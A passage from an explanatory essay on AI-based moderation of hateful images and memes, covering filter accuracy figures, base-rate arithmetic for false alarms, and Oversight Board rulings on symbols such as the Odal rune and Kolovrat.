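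Chu and colleagues then built a filter that reverses the substitution. One model describes the scene, another rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and a third judges the result. The filter caught 92.7 per cent of the hateful test pictures and wrongly flagged three of 3,650 innocent ones, or 0.082 per cent. Without the rewriting step it caught 69.2 per cent. A censor using this method would have to replace the fruit with a man and tanks. That would be harder, because a banana gives no hint of which scene it stands for, while an animal in human clothes already suggests a person.

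These results are close to the invented figures at the start of this section, so the same arithmetic applies. About half the test pictures were hateful, and 99.9 per cent of the filter's flags were correct. If one upload in ten thousand were hateful, only about 10 per cent of the flags would be correct. The test produced just three false alarms, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be several times lower or about three times higher. Most of the innocent test pictures were AI-generated scenes of everyday life, which may be easier for the filter to classify than what people really post.

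A second filter, a small model trained on labelled examples, caught 97.2 per cent. It caught 96.6 per cent of the Labubu pictures although its training set had none, so it could handle a new character within a familiar kind of substitution. It was the better filter by the usual combined measure of accuracy, but its published scores imply roughly 50 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1.3 per cent. If one picture in ten thousand were hateful, fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. A platform that had to justify its removals should probably choose the first filter, even though it catches less.

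Results for captioned memes are less encouraging. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four older models on 500 memes, half of them hateful. After seeing three solved examples, GPT-4o mini caught 57 per cent of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the rest. Qwen2 wrongly flagged 13 per cent but caught only 32 per cent of the hateful ones. Two models flagged a harmless meme apparently because it contained the word "Jewish", and two missed the cruelty in a picture of a distressed migrant family captioned as a family trip. Newer systems also have trouble with this kind of meme. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) attributes most of its detector's remaining errors to highly implicit memes, which have no insulting words or obvious target.

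Some pictures convey a message only when seen together. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes a historical pair of cartoons, the first of which shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer. The antisemitic claim that he has grown rich by ruining them comes across only through the contrast with the second. A filter that checks uploads one at a time would have to judge each cartoon without the other.

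Supporters of broader detection argue that hateful groups choose innocent-looking symbols because moderators overlook them. Cohen Montemayor (2025) makes this argument on behalf of the advocacy group CyberWell in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13 Regarding New Cases Involving Symbols*. Her main example is the inverted red triangle, which she says people have used on Meta's platforms to incite violence against Jews and Israelis. If a platform waits until each symbol is notorious, the people targeted by the symbol have to put up with it in the meantime.

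*Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, shows how hard it is to moderate symbols fairly. Meta keeps three lists of symbols. It generally removes those on the first two wherever they appear, unless the post is, for example, a political discussion. The third list is for symbols with common innocent uses, such as the Odal rune, a letter from an old alphabet that the Nazis adopted as a symbol. Specialists judge these in context. The Board agreed with Meta that a post combining the rune with a swastika necklace and the slogan "Defend Europe" should come down, and that a drawing of the rune with a neutral account of its history should stay up. A filter that looked only for the rune would have treated both posts the same way and got one of them wrong.

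The Board worried that Meta was removing too many innocent references to listed symbols and that Meta did not collect detailed enough data to know. The Board asked for an automatic alarm for when a symbol led to a sudden rise in wrongful removals. Some members also objected to the removal of a third post, which combined a type of swastika called the Kolovrat with expressions of Slavic pride. They disputed any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism.

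Filters that can interpret symbols give free-expression advocates another reason to worry, because a company can use the same model to find racist caricatures with animal faces or fruit arranged like tanks. With a system such as VMODA, it only has to rewrite the rule. International human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be necessary, proportionate and the least intrusive that would work, and the Board holds Meta to that standard. The members who objected to removing the Kolovrat post suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending it or reduced its reach. These measures are milder than deletion, but Weibo restricted the milk carton in a similar way.
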